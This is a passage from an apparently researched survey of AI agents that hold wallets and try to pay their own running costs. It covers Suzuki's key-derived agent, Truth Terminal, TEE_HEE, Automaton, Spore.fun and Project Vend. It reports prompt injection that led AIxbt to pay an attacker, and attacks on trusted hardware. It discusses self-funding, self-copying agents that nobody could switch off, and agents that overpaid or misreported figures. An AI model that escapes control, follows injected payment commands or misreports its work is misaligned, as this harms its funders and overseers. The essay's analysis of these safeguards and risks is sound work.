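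There seems to be no public account of the agents running on the main network, although a contract can run without anyone writing about it. In *OpenLife*, a later project with language-model agents, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) refer to the contracts as "our earlier LIFE project" and say it sought minimal conditions under which economic agents could live for themselves. This description doesn't establish whether the project went beyond the test stage.

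### A neural network made from a private key

Keisuke Suzuki of Hokkaido University has built an agent that must pay for every step it takes, whether or not it reproduces. The payment is a late addition to the design. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) is mainly about how anyone can tell that an agent on a blockchain is still the same agent. Normally they can't, because whoever holds the key to an agent's account can replace the software behind it, and the account will look the same from outside.

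His answer is to make the software out of the key. The agent is a small neural network, and its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, come from a standard function called HKDF, which stretches a short secret into a longer string of bytes:

$$W = \mathrm{HKDF}(sk, \mathit{tag})$$

Here $sk$ is the agent's 32-byte private key, $\mathit{tag}$ is a fixed label, and $W$ is a 1,664-byte string that supplies the network's 416 weights. A key always gives the same weights, which are unrelated to those from any other key.

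To register the agent, its operator posts the public key and a short fingerprint of the weights on the Solana blockchain, along with a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the public key and the weights come from the same private key, without revealing that key.

After that, an ordinary workstation does the computing. At each step it runs the network once, produces a proof that it used weights with the registered fingerprint, signs the result with the agent's key and sends everything to a program on Solana. The program checks the proof, the signature and whether the step continues from the last recorded state. When Suzuki substituted different weights, the program rejected the step.

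The network is tiny, with five inputs, sixteen internal values and five outputs, and it does no useful work. It is untrained, so its weights are effectively random, and in the basic version they never change. One agent of this version, run without any charge, completed 166 steps in 2.36 days. The workstation software had to be restarted twice, once after a network outage, and each time the agent resumed from the state recorded on the blockchain.

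### The charge and the "aliveness" condition

For the paying version, Suzuki gave the agent an account on Solana whose address depends on the agent's public key. The account has no private key, so nobody can sign a payment out of it, not even the operator who funded it. Money leaves only through a fixed charge, which the Solana program deducts at every accepted step and sends to an "incinerator", an address that destroys whatever it receives.

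The program accepts a step only if the agent passes what Suzuki calls an aliveness test. The step must carry a valid signature from the agent's key, it must follow on from the agent's last recorded state, and the agent's account must have money in it. In symbols:

$$K\ \text{valid} \;\land\; \mathrm{Stream}(K)\ \text{advancing} \;\land\; F_{\mathrm{econ}}(K) > 0$$

$K$ is the agent's pair of keys, $\mathrm{Stream}(K)$ is the signed chain of its past states, $F_{\mathrm{econ}}(K)$ is its account balance, and $\land$ means "and". The Solana program is stricter than the formula because it requires a balance above 10,000,000 lamports, or 0.01 SOL (Solana's currency). This threshold is higher than Solana's minimum account balance, so the charge can never close the account.

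"Aliveness" is a bold name for this test, though Suzuki uses it only in an operational sense. The test determines whether the next step is admissible, but it can't make that step happen. The agent is also charged per step, not per day, so if the operator switches off the workstation for a year, the agent pays nothing in that time and still has enough money when the operator comes back.

In the longest run with the charge, the agent started with 12,000,000 lamports and paid 10,000 at each step. Its balance after $n$ steps was therefore

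$$B_n = 12{,}000{,}000 - 10{,}000\,n$$

After 168 steps this gives 10,320,000 lamports, the balance Suzuki reports. The agent was then 320,000 lamports above the floor, enough for about 32 more steps. It would have stopped after 200 steps, leaving 10,000,000 lamports, five-sixths of its original money, in the account, where neither the agent nor the operator could reach them. Anyone can let the agent continue by making a new deposit.

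This run ended above the floor, so it did not test what happens when the money runs low. Suzuki tested that on a separate, disposable agent by draining its account below the floor and submitting another step. Solana processed the transaction, the program rejected the step for lack of funds, and the network kept the transaction fee. The lost fee shows that the rule on the blockchain stopped the agent, because a check on the workstation would have blocked the step before any fee was due.

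### Who pays the actual costs

The charge doesn't pay for any running costs, because the incinerator destroys the money. Each step requires a Solana transaction fee, which came from another account that the operator had also filled. Each step also requires a proof, which took a graphics card about 53 seconds to compute. The proofs for all 168 steps took about 147 minutes of computing, and the agent's account paid for none of it.

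Solana's basic fee is 5,000 lamports per signature. A step in the basic version has two signatures, so its fee is 10,000 lamports, which happens to equal the charge. But Suzuki did not calibrate the charge to real fees or to the price of computing the proofs, and left that for later work.

The agent has no income, so its expected revenue is zero in the inequality that Qu and colleagues use for self-funding agents, and it can't break even at any positive cost. Its money also had no value, because it ran on Solana's devnet, a public test network where SOL is free and which the operator may reset. Suzuki acknowledges that the mechanism demonstrates "involuntary expenditure rather than economic self-maintenance".

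The network also could not have done anything about its falling balance. The charge was the same whatever its five outputs were, and its inputs were synthetic numbers that contained no information about the account. That alone makes it doubtful that a charge of this kind could make an agent precarious. In another extension of the design, the agent has an internal variable called "energy" that a control rule keeps near a target value, but Suzuki points out that it is virtual and has no connection to the balance. He suggests linking the two in future.

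### Who can still stop the agent

On 2 August 2026, Suzuki permanently gave up the power to change the programs on Solana, so nobody can now lower the floor, waive the charge or add a way to withdraw the money. The guarantee is weaker for the self-copying contracts, where he lists the authority to upgrade a contract as one of the remaining weaknesses.

The agent is nonetheless easy to stop. Suzuki names four things it needs to keep running: a working Solana network, a balance above the floor, a computer that produces the proofs, and a signature from a designated key, which he calls the environment oracle, on the input to each step. In his experiments the operator controlled both the computer and the oracle key, and could therefore halt the agent by closing a program on the workstation.

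The private key sits unencrypted on the workstation, so the operator could also act as the agent, as could a thief who copied the key. The design cannot recover from such a theft, because the thief could calculate any successor key that the software derives from the stolen one. The thief could not take the money out of the agent's account but could burn it by submitting steps until the balance reached the floor.

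By the test of control, this account comes closer to self-ownership than the Plantoid's first treasury did, because nobody can redirect the funds. But the agent can't buy anything with them either, and they are safe from its operator largely because they are of no use to anyone.

Suzuki mentions two ways to reduce the operator's power, neither of which the current agent uses. One is to keep the key inside a trusted execution environment, as in Spore.fun, an experiment with self-copying AI agents. The other is to split the key among several computers that produce the proofs jointly, much like the key shares that Buterin proposed in 2013.

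Suzuki also sketches an agent that could earn money, spend it by signing with its own key, and have offspring whose keys derive from its own, so that anyone could verify their descent. The account can already receive deposits, so income would only require someone willing to pay. But he warns against judging these additions one at a time. An agent with its own income no longer needs its funder, and one whose key and oracle are spread over many computers no longer needs a single operator. An agent with both features that could also reproduce would fund and copy itself, and no one person could switch it off. He therefore regards the agent's present dependence on its operator as a safeguard. Before anyone combines income with reproduction, he wants a way for a group to pause an agent by vote.

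## Language-model agents with wallets, and who controls the keys

Suzuki's agent has money but can't buy anything with it. An agent built on a large language model can read an invoice and choose between two hosting companies, and it can also pay if its developer gives it a wallet. The agent has sole control of the money only if no one else can stop or redirect a payment.

### The path of a payment

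Suppose an agent needs to pay 20 dollars for another month on a rented server. The agent program sends the language model its instructions, the invoice and the wallet's balance. The model replies with text proposing a payment, including the recipient, amount and currency. This text can't move money by itself. The program checks it against any rules the developer has written and builds a transaction, which the wallet signs. The program then sends the signed transaction to a blockchain network, which settles the payment if the signature is valid and the balance is large enough.

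Several parties can stop the payment before it reaches the network. The company that runs the model can refuse the request or close the developer's account, leaving the agent with no proposal to act on. The host can switch off the server. The developer can make the program wait for a person's approval, perhaps only for payments above 50 dollars. If another firm keeps the key for the developer (a custodial wallet), it can refuse to sign the payment.

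Once a blockchain payment has settled, nobody can reverse it. A bank can often recall a transfer sent to the wrong account, but on a blockchain the recipient has to send the money back. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, find that outsiders can still exert some control through custodial wallets, the exchanges where people turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and the issuers of stablecoins, which are tokens designed to keep a fixed price, usually one dollar. Allen and colleagues note that Circle and Tether, which issue the main dollar stablecoins, freeze tokens in response to sanctions requests. A freeze stops the holder from spending the tokens but doesn't by itself return them to the payer.

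Agents have already made large unintended payments. Marino and Juels mention Lobstar Wilde, an agent whose 100-dollar tip became a transfer of tokens worth 450,000 dollars. Another agent, AIxbt, sent an attacker about 100,000 dollars' worth of ether after the attacker inserted commands into its input. A blockchain network does not reject such payments, because their signatures are valid.

A limit of 1,000 dollars a day would have prevented almost all of this damage if the program or the wallet had enforced it. Writing the limit into the model's instructions isn't enough, because an attacker who can get the model to make a payment may also be able to get it to ignore the limit. Allen and colleagues recommend spending caps on the blockchain and "circuit breakers" that suspend an agent's permissions when its spending suddenly rises. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) states that "blockchain does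 not make agents trustworthy" and that they still need wallet policies, logs and controls outside the blockchain.

*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) classifies agents by how much of this path they complete alone. Assistive agents only give advice, and semi-autonomous agents make payments within set permissions. Fully autonomous agents manage their own funds and sign without human approval. Agents that pay for their own operation out of blockchain income fall in one of the parts of the classification with the fewest examples, so in May 2026 they were still mostly an idea.

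### Prices that software can read

Web servers have long had a standard code, 402, that means "Payment Required", but small payments for web pages never caught on. Allen and colleagues attribute this to the effort of deciding whether an article is worth three cents, which few readers want to make. Software can make such decisions quickly under a policy that its user sets once, so the x402 standard revives the code for agents. When an agent requests a page or some data, the server replies with code 402 and a price. The agent's wallet signs a payment, usually in a stablecoin, and the agent repeats the request with the payment attached. The server checks the payment and delivers the page or data. The agent doesn't need an account with the seller, which makes x402 convenient for a program that buys from hundreds of sites.

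Agents can also pay without cryptocurrency. Stripe, Visa and Mastercard have developed products that let agents make purchases over existing payment networks, and a group of payment companies has introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which also covers stablecoins and other cryptocurrencies. In August 2026, Fortune reported that the internet company Cloudflare had launched a permanent ID tool and a wallet for AI shopping. Such products weaken the old argument that software needs bitcoins because banks won't open accounts for it. But an agent that pays by card spends from the account of a person or company, who can cancel the card. An agent with its own stablecoin wallet doesn't need an account holder, though the stablecoin's issuer can still freeze its tokens.

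### Truth Terminal

The best-known agent with a wallet is Truth Terminal, which journalists often call the first AI millionaire. Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand, made it in 2024 as an art project about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI to act in people's interests. According to Index.vn's *AI bot that posts unusual content receives $50,000 in Bitcoin from tech*, it grew out of Infinite Backrooms, an experiment in which two chatbots running Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus exchanged 9,000 messages without supervision. The chatbots kept returning to "goatse", an obscene picture from the early internet, and turned it into a kind of prophecy.

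Ayrey used material from these conversations to fine-tune Llama 70B, a language model that anyone can download and modify. The training data was only about 500 megabytes. The bot started posting on X in June 2024, often about how ideas spread, and it kept posting about the goatse religion. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin.

#### Who made the GOAT token

The larger sums came from a token called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, which appeared in October 2024. Accounts differ on how much the bot contributed to the token's success. Marino and Juels write that somebody gave Truth Terminal a wallet containing GOAT and that promotion then raised the value of the holding to over $1 million. They present this as an example of what agents with wallets can do. Agnew writes in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* that cryptocurrency traders responding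 to the bot's posts both created and promoted the token.

Agnew's version is more likely to be right about the token's creation, because it comes from the introduction to an interview in which Ayrey says that people felt an urge to make coins out of the bot's ideas. The two versions also overlap, since the joke and much of the publicity came from the bot's posts, while traders issued the token and bid up its price.

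Other traders then sent the bot their own tokens, hoping for a mention. According to CryptoRank, the bot's treasury came to hold more than 500 tokens worth a total of 43 million dollars. GOAT did not remain the largest holding, according to Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding*.

Most of this wealth was on paper. CryptoRank warned that the bot could not sell its tokens quickly without all but killing the projects behind them. If a bot holds a million tokens priced at 1 dollar, but buyers want only 20,000 of them near that price, it can't raise a million dollars. The income was also largely gifts, as it was for terra0's bonsai, and depended on such tokens being in fashion. The bot's income could still pay for a lot of computing. If hosting the model cost 50,000 dollars a year, Andreessen's gift alone would cover the first year.

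#### Who approves the posts and payments

IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey* claims that Truth Terminal manages its account and generates content without human involvement. Ayrey's own description contradicts this. He told Agnew that the model generates several continuations of a text and that he picks the parts that seem interesting to him from among them. He is something like the bot's editor, even if he writes none of its lines.

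Ayrey also has access to the money. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* points out that both the bot and its creator hold the private key and the login for the X account, so outsiders can't tell which of them is acting. Ayrey sold the treasury's holding in a token called Fartcoin privately, on the condition that the tokens be "held responsibly", according to Jakobson in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future*. Truth Terminal is therefore not self-owning in the sense of control, because Ayrey can spend or redirect everything it has.

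The bot doesn't legally own itself either. CryptoRank's *Truth Terminal foundation brings independent AI to crypto* reported that Ayrey, after a review, found he was legally responsible for the bot's wallet and intellectual property. He set up a foundation and a treasury, with authority to hire a team and buy processors, and announced that in 2025 he wanted to make the bot a "sovereign, independent entity". A foundation can own property and sign contracts, so Ayrey wouldn't have to do so personally. But if the bot's assets pass to the foundation, the foundation will own them instead of the bot, and the people who run it will decide what the money buys.

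Ayrey's role also made him a target for hackers, who could profit from the bot's fame without its keys. They took over his personal X account, advertised a worthless token to his followers and made off with more than 600,000 dollars, according to Cointelegraph's *Truth Terminal founder's X account hacked to shill scam memecoin*.

### Keys that no person has seen

In 2024, people from Nous Research, an AI company, and from the Ethereum research group Flashbots tried to lock themselves out of a bot they had made, called TEE_HEE, which had an X account and an Ethereum wallet. They ran its program inside a trusted execution environment, where it generated the wallet's private key itself. Locking them out of the X account was harder, because they had known the password and could have used the usual recovery procedures. The program therefore chose new passwords itself and closed the other ways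 they might have regained access.

The makers also wanted strangers to be able to verify this. The chip produces a signed proof of which code it is running, called an *attestation*. Anyone can build the program from its published code and check that its fingerprint matches the one in the attestation. TEE_HEE's attestation also included the name of the X account, and the program issued the attestation only after changing the passwords. Someone who checks all of this can tell which program controls the account and, if the hardware works as advertised, that the makers cannot read the passwords or alter the program while it runs.

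This still left the makers and others with considerable power over the bot. The makers acknowledged that they could shut down the single machine that ran it. X could have suspended the account. The language model ran outside the TEE, and the program reached it through a service called OpenRouter, which the makers trusted to relay the model's answers unaltered. A dishonest OpenRouter employee could have written the bot's posts without knowing any password.

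The makers had also programmed TEE_HEE to reveal its account credentials to them after seven days, so that they could recover the account or pass it on to another AI. They had a good reason to do this, because if the only copy of a key is in one machine and the machine breaks, whatever the key controls is lost for good. The makers can keep a backup, but then the program no longer has exclusive control.

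#### What the hardware can't guarantee

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, that weakened the case for relying on such hardware. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an employee of Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses TEEs, explains the consequences. With physical access to a server and about $1,000 of equipment, the researchers extracted the keys that sign attestations on Intel's chips. Anyone with such a key can forge a convincing attestation for a program running outside protected hardware. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind outside the scope of their products' protection, and no software update can fix the weakness.

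A TEE therefore offers much better protection in a guarded data centre than in a stranger's basement. This is a problem for self-funding programs, because the procedure on the Bitcoin Wiki relied on TEEs so that a program could move to a stranger's server. It is also a problem for attestation, because a signed statement about the software doesn't necessarily show where the machine is. The Ritual employee found that attestations from Google's cloud service for Intel's current TEEs did not prove that the machine was in a Google building. Intel has designed a way for operators to sign for the machines they control, but the tools for it were not yet available.

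Running the same program on several hosts helps against tampering, because one honest host is enough to reveal that another's results differ. But it makes secret keys less safe, because every host that stores a key could leak it. Splitting the key among the hosts avoids this but slows the system.

The host can also interfere without reading or changing anything inside the TEE. Allen and colleagues describe how an operator might interrupt a program and restart it from an earlier saved state, which erases everything it has recorded since. An agent that discovered on Tuesday that a supplier was cheating could be restarted on Wednesday from Monday's saved state and order from the supplier again. The blockchain would still list the earlier payments, but not the agent's reasons for stopping them. Programs can guard against this by having several machines keep track of the latest state, though existing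 systems often do so incorrectly, according to the survey.

If the attacker obtained AIxbt's ether by injecting commands, as Marino and Juels describe, even perfect hardware would not have prevented the loss. A TEE keeps a key from being copied, but it doesn't check whether a payment is sensible before signing it. Protecting against bad payments requires other safeguards, such as spending caps.

### Automation, autonomy and self-sovereignty

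*Setting Your Pet Rock Free* calls any AI without an attestation of exclusive control over its accounts "just a sophisticated puppet". But exclusive control isn't necessary for making one's own decisions, since a human employee can make them while using a company account whose password the employer knows. It isn't sufficient either, because TEE_HEE's attestation showed that its makers could not post in its name, yet they had written the program that told it to post every thirty minutes. The essay also claims that "true property is defined by what one can independently defend." By that definition, most people don't own the money in their bank accounts, because they rely on banks and courts to defend it.

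Allen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of autonomy. An agent has *intelligence autonomy* if it acts on what it perceives and learns rather than just following fixed rules. A program has *execution autonomy* if other people can't easily tamper with it, censor it or shut it down. De Filippi made much the same distinction between decisional and operational autonomy when discussing the Plantoid. The self-copying contracts of Masumori and colleagues have very little intelligence autonomy but a good deal of execution autonomy, provided nobody can replace their shared code. Truth Terminal has a good deal of intelligence autonomy but very little execution autonomy.

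A wallet doesn't make the model smarter or make it harder for the operator to switch off the server. According to the survey, it gives the agent only automation, the ability to trade and pay without a person approving each step, which conventional payment systems can also provide. The one advantage of blockchains noted in the survey is that they can treat a program's payments exactly like a person's. A firm that wanted to block payments by agents would find this harder on a blockchain than on a card network it controls.

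Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) are more hopeful about keys in their interview study, *Trustless Autonomy*. They argue that "DeAgents", which combine language-model agents with smart contracts and TEEs, can achieve self-sovereignty by owning the private keys to their wallets. "Trustless" means that users don't have to rely on an operator's honesty. Suppose a hundred people each deposit 500 dollars with an agent that invests for them. If its developer has the key, they have to trust the developer with 50,000 dollars. If only the program in the TEE has the key, they can check the code beforehand and have to trust the chip and the data centre instead.

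This is compatible with the survey's conclusion, because Hu and colleagues are describing hardware and contracts that restrict the operator in ways a wallet alone does not. But "self-sovereignty" is too strong a word for exclusive possession of a key. While TEE_HEE's key stayed in its TEE, the bot was arguably self-owning in the sense of control, since nobody else could spend its ether, but anyone who could cut the machine's power could still shut it down.

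The subtitle of Hu and colleagues' study includes the phrase "governance dilemma", which the investment agent illustrates. Suppose the model misreads a fraudulent website and starts sending deposits to it. The developer can't correct the program or move the money to safety, because the protection against theft also blocks these interventions. Shutting down the machine stops the losses, but if it holds the only key, the depositors can't recover the rest of their money. It would be better to decide before the launch who may intervene and how. For instance, a smart contract could return the deposits after a month without activity. Marino and Juels want researchers to develop kill switches for contracts that agents deploy, and to test agents' abilities with blockchains before release.

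Someone also has to be responsible for the losses. American financial rules for cryptocurrency apply mainly to businesses that exchange it or run services for others, and much less to people who spend their own. Allen and colleagues ask who the operator is when an agent runs such a service and pays for it from its own wallet. Truth Terminal's operator was Ayrey, who chose its posts and could move its money. When an agent's developer can do neither, Allen and colleagues think it is unclear whom the authorities could take action against.

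## Agents that must earn their running costs

An agent with the only copy of its key can still go broke. Somebody has to pay for its server and its language model, and if the agent is to do this itself, it needs an income. With its five costs written out, the break-even condition of Qu and colleagues is:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\mathrm{inf}} + C_{\mathrm{tool}} + C_{\mathrm{cloud}} + C_{\mathrm{tx}} + C_{\mathrm{retry}}$$

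The costs are, in order, inference (running the language model), tools, hosting, transaction fees and retries. Retries are easy to overlook, but model providers charge full price for useless answers too.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent starts with 100 dollars. Each day it spends 2.20 dollars on inference, 0.50 on a search tool, 0.80 on a server, 0.10 on transaction fees and 0.40 on failed attempts, or 4 dollars in all. It earns 1 dollar a day, so it loses 3 dollars a day and runs out of money after about 33 days:

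$$\frac{100}{4 - 1} \approx 33.3$$

Without income, the agent would have lasted 25 days. If it is still running on day 30, it must have received some money, but it is three days from stopping. Survival for a few weeks is therefore poor evidence that an agent breaks even.

The condition also treats all revenue alike, whoever pays it and why. A customer pays for a translation, a trader buys the agent's token hoping to sell it at a higher price, and a donor gives money expecting little in return. The agent in the example could break even solely because one donor sends it 3 dollars a day.

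Qu and colleagues sort agents into four levels. Level 1 agents depend on a sponsor for money, accounts and computing. Level 2 agents control their own funds and break even, but one host can still shut them down. Level 3 agents also copy themselves to new hosts faster than anyone removes the copies, and Level 4 agents can revise their own strategies and code as conditions change. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues found little evidence that agents could support themselves for long in realistic conditions, so for now the interesting boundary is the one between Level 1 and Level 2.

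### Automaton, which stops at a balance of zero

In February 2026 Sigil Wen, a Canadian engineer, announced that he had built the first AI that earns its own existence. His program, Automaton, is open source. Christopher (2026) points out in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* that wallets for agents, the x402 payment standard and agents that wake up at intervals to look for work already existed. Wen combined them and required the agent to earn enough to keep running.

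A person starts an automaton by giving it a name, its creator's address and a first instruction. The project's documentation, Conway Research's *Automaton*, calls this instruction the genesis prompt. The program generates an Ethereum wallet and uses it to sign in to the services it will pay for. It then runs in a loop. Each turn, the language model receives the agent's identity, balance and history and chooses an action, which the program carries out. The agent can run commands on a Linux server, put up websites, register domain names and make payments. A background process monitors the balance even when the loop is paused.

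The balance determines how the agent operates:

| Tier | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Normal | Uses a leading model and wakes up often |
| Low compute | Switches to a cheaper model, wakes up less often and drops inessential tasks |
| Critical | Keeps inference to a minimum and looks for any source of revenue |
| Dead | Stops, because the balance is zero |

Suzuki's agent paid the same charge per step however little it had left, but an automaton spends less when its balance is low. If the agent in the example cuts its costs from 4 dollars a day to 2 and still earns 1, its 100 dollars will last 100 days instead of 33. A cheaper model may do worse work, though, and if income falls to 25 cents a day, the money will last only 57 days.

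An automaton that does well can copy itself. It rents a new server for the copy, called its child, puts money in the child's wallet, writes its genesis prompt and starts the child. The child has to earn its own running costs and can exchange messages with its parent. If the parent is losing money, funding a child reduces the time the parent can keep running. In the original example, giving a child 20 dollars would reduce that time by almost a week.

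Automatons can also edit their own code while running, except for a few protected files. One of these contains three laws, which require the agent to never harm anyone, to earn its existence by honest work, and to never deceive. The law against harm takes precedence over the agent's survival. Conway Research calls the laws immutable, but the code is open source, so a person can change them before starting an automaton. The model also receives the laws as text and, as with spending limits, may not follow them.

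#### What Wen supplies

Automatons rent their servers and models from Conway Cloud, a service Wen set up to sell computing for stablecoins without asking customers to identify themselves. OKX's *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment* describes the arrangement as an open-source body with a closed-source "vital system". An automaton could in principle buy elsewhere, since some other providers also accept cryptocurrency. But one that uses only Conway Cloud depends on its maker's firm for everything it needs to run, and on companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models Conway Cloud resells.

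The person who starts an automaton, called its creator, has the right to inspect every change it makes to itself. Conway Research describes no trusted execution environment, so whoever operates the machine can probably also copy the wallet's key. The creator can send the agent money with a single command. The documentation uses 5 dollars as an example, although it also calls honest work "the only path to survival".

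#### Whether any automaton breaks even

Wen announced on his website that the first automaton "is earning", according to Banyan Hill's *The Internet Is Being Rebuilt for Machines*, an investment newsletter that gives no amount. Wen was no more specific about earnings in an interview two days after the launch. According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), he said thousands of automatons were running and the server credits he loaded, $1,000 at a time, were gone within minutes. He had maxed out his personal credit cards trying to keep up.

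This shows high demand for computing that Wen paid for. It isn't evidence of revenue, and it means Wen sponsored at least some of these agents. When asked what earned money, he was deliberately vague, because an agent with a profitable strategy on a prediction market wouldn't advertise it, just as a human trader wouldn't. That is a fair reason to conceal a strategy, but he could have published an agent's total income and costs without revealing it. He also expected most automatons to fail and a few to do very well.

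In May 2026, the project's code had 4,524 stars (bookmarks by users of the code-sharing site GitHub), according to SourcePulse's *automaton by Conway-Research*. Nobody seems to have published what any automaton has earned and spent over even one month. In February, Christopher wrote that nobody had yet verified whether Conway Cloud worked at any meaningful scale.

One account from Conway Cloud, Tiphis's *Surviving as an AI Agent*, does give a balance. It is written in the voice of an agent called Fortune Cat, which had about $7.61 left after running for more than 230 hours. The agent had started 371 worker agents, all of which had since stopped. The article lists "revenue models that actually work", mainly tips for technical articles, but doesn't give the income from any of them. Even if everything in it is true, the agent was nearly out of money and was asking readers for tips, with a wallet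 address at the end of the article.

Automatons belong at Level 1 until someone publishes better figures, even though they have the wallet and copying procedure of agents at higher levels. Buterin, whose 2013 articles asked how a program could run a company, objected to the project for another reason. According to Christopher, he argued that agents that lengthen the feedback loop between people and AI are a step in the wrong direction, and that Ethereum should provide guardrails for AI. This objection would be stronger if the agents started to break even, because their creators could no longer stop them by withholding money.

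### Spore.fun, where agents lived on token sales

Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which rents out computing in trusted execution environments, launched Spore.fun on 25 December 2024. They described it as "Hunger Games for AI agents". Each agent had to raise money, pay for its own computing and reproduce, or die.

A new agent issued its own token through Pump.fun, a service for launching joke currencies on the Solana blockchain. It then opened an account on X, where it posted memes, announced prices and replied to people. The agent was to use the treasury from the token launch to pay rent for running on Phala's own machines. If the token reached a valuation of 500,000 dollars, the agent could have offspring. If the token did not reach that valuation within a set time, such as 14 days, the agent was programmed to destroy itself, and any money it had left went into a common treasury.

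The offspring received a copy of the parent's settings with random changes, for example in how often to post or how to phrase prompts. All the agents used the same language model.

The valuation was the token's price multiplied by the total number of tokens. If there are a billion tokens and the last buyer paid a twentieth of a cent for one, the valuation is 500,000 dollars, although buyers may have spent far less than that in total. The threshold therefore measured traders' demand for the token, not the agent's ability to pay its bills. An agent with enough money for a year's rent would still have had to destroy itself if its token's valuation had not reached the threshold by the deadline.

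#### Thirteen offspring and one survivor

*Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) provides the best evidence on the experiment. Hu and Rong collected 17,214 posts that the original agent made between January and April 2025, of which 946 were original posts and the rest replies. They also traced the agents' transactions on Solana and interviewed two of the developers for an hour each. The posts come only from the original agent, so they are less useful for understanding its descendants, and much of what the study reports about the launches relies on the developers' own accounts.

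The original agent had two children, called Adam and Eve. Six agents followed in the third generation, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By May 2025 all thirteen descendants were dead. The original was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet on 18 May and a token valued at $1.1 million.

If the agent cost 50 dollars a day to run, its wallet could have paid for more than six years. But Hu and Rong don't report its running costs or what the wallet contained. If much of the balance was in the agent's own token, selling it would have pushed the price down, a problem Truth Terminal also had with its treasury. The original Spore.fun agent is a good candidate for Level 2, at least as of May 2025, but the published figures aren't enough to tell whether it broke even.

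Its income came from speculation. Anyone could read its posts for free, and the token did not entitle buyers to any work. One developer recalled that the market was "so hot" when Adam and Eve launched that money poured into both tokens almost immediately. Hu and Rong conclude that hype could matter more to an agent's early prospects than anything in its code. Such a business can make money very quickly, but it depends on buyers continuing to believe that others will pay more for the token.

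#### Trading bots and the developers' repairs

Hype attracted traders who competed with the agents for buyers' money. On Pump.fun, a new token starts cheap and its price rises by a fixed formula with each purchase. The wallets that paid for the agents' launches were public, so traders known as snipers could watch them with bots. When a new token appeared, the bots bought the cheap supply in the same block. Ordinary buyers then had to pay a higher price, and the bots could sell to them at a profit. Little of the buyers' money was left to support the new agent.

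Hu and Rong write that snipers wiped out Generation 1 in this way. They presumably mean the original agent's first attempts to launch offspring, since that agent survived. The developers hastily wrote a patch that spread the money over seven candidate tokens and kept the one that snipers had affected least. Genuine buyers who had picked one of the other tokens fared badly and complained. For the next generation, the developers had the agent launch candidates at random, watch the first purchases and abandon any token whose purchases looked suspicious. The agent published a token's address only once the buying looked natural.

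Hu and Rong compare this arms race to the coevolution of predators and prey, though the comparison fits the snipers better than the agents. Developers wrote and installed the agents' defences, whereas evolution would have required offspring with better defences to survive and pass them on. Hu and Rong acknowledge that the repairs were crucial to later generations' survival, and ask whether the agents were really living in the wild or in a "digital terrarium".

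People also had other kinds of power over the agents. The developers could end any agent at will with a kill switch. X limited accounts to 2,400 posts a day and required a verified phone number for developer access, which an agent can't easily get without a person's help. Every reply to an agent went into its memory and affected its later posts, so trolls who repeated an insult often enough could get the agent to repeat it. An agent that raises money by being entertaining can lose its income this way even if it keeps all its keys.

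Adam and Eve came to represent different economic policies. When a developer proposed letting the community contribute to their offspring's settings, Adam's account rejected the idea and Eve's welcomed it. Tong then drew up separate rules for their descendants. Adam's would launch quickly and without protection against snipers, while Eve's would limit individual contributions and reserve part of the treasury for operating costs. Hu and Rong attribute the split to the agents' different memories, since their code was identical. With only two agents, chance explains the split equally well, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

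Reserving money for operating costs is still a sensible rule for an agent with such erratic income. For example, an agent that earned 1,000 dollars in its first week and nothing afterwards could run for 250 days at 4 dollars a day, if nothing else used up the money.

### Earning money from goods and services

Some experiments test whether an agent can earn money by providing something useful. The best known is Project Vend, in which Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had a version of Claude, which they named Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to make a profit and included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

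Claudius lost money in the first phase, which Anthropic described in June 2025. Employees talked it into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. In the second phase, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025), weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and Claudius also had machines in New York and London.

Anthropic had switched to newer models and given Claudius better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and collect a customer's payment before ordering. Making it check prices and delivery times before it answered a request was one of the most effective changes. The managers also gave Claudius a boss, an agent called Seymour Cash, who was meant to impose discipline. Cash cut the number of discounts by about 80 percent, but approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused, and the number of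 refunds tripled. In one message, Cash told Claudius that the shop had 2,649.20 dollars of its 15,000-dollar revenue target and 12,287.25 to go, when the correct remainder was 12,350.80.

Anthropic kept changing several things at once, and customers had also grown tired of pressing Claudius for discounts, so it is hard to tell what made the shop profitable.

The profits don't show that Claudius would have met the break-even condition either. Andon Labs' staff delivered the goods and stocked the shelves, and people had to rescue the agents from awkward situations with customers. Anthropic mentions no charge to the shop for this labour, floor space or the language model. Suppose the shop buys goods for 280 dollars a week and sells them for 400, making a profit of 120 dollars. If it also had to pay 60 dollars for stocking and 70 for inference, it would lose 10. Claudius, a Level 1 agent, also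 could not pay suppliers by itself, because Anthropic wanted a human to check every purchase.

#### A simulated year of vending

Andon Labs also runs a simulation, Vending-Bench, which is easier to repeat. In its second version, an agent starts with 500 dollars and operates a vending machine for a simulated year. It looks for suppliers, some of which try to cheat it, and deals with late deliveries and refund requests. The agent pays 2 dollars a day for the machine's spot and goes bankrupt after missing ten payments, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*.

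Its instructions also price inference at 100 dollars per million tokens (pieces of words) that it writes. A run produces 60 to 100 million tokens, so if the simulation deducts the full price, inference costs 6,000 to 10,000 dollars a year, compared with 730 for the pitch. Qu and colleagues found that researchers lacked comprehensive tests that count both an agent's revenue and its costs, and deducting inference would partly address this. However, the price is arbitrary and the customers are simulated.

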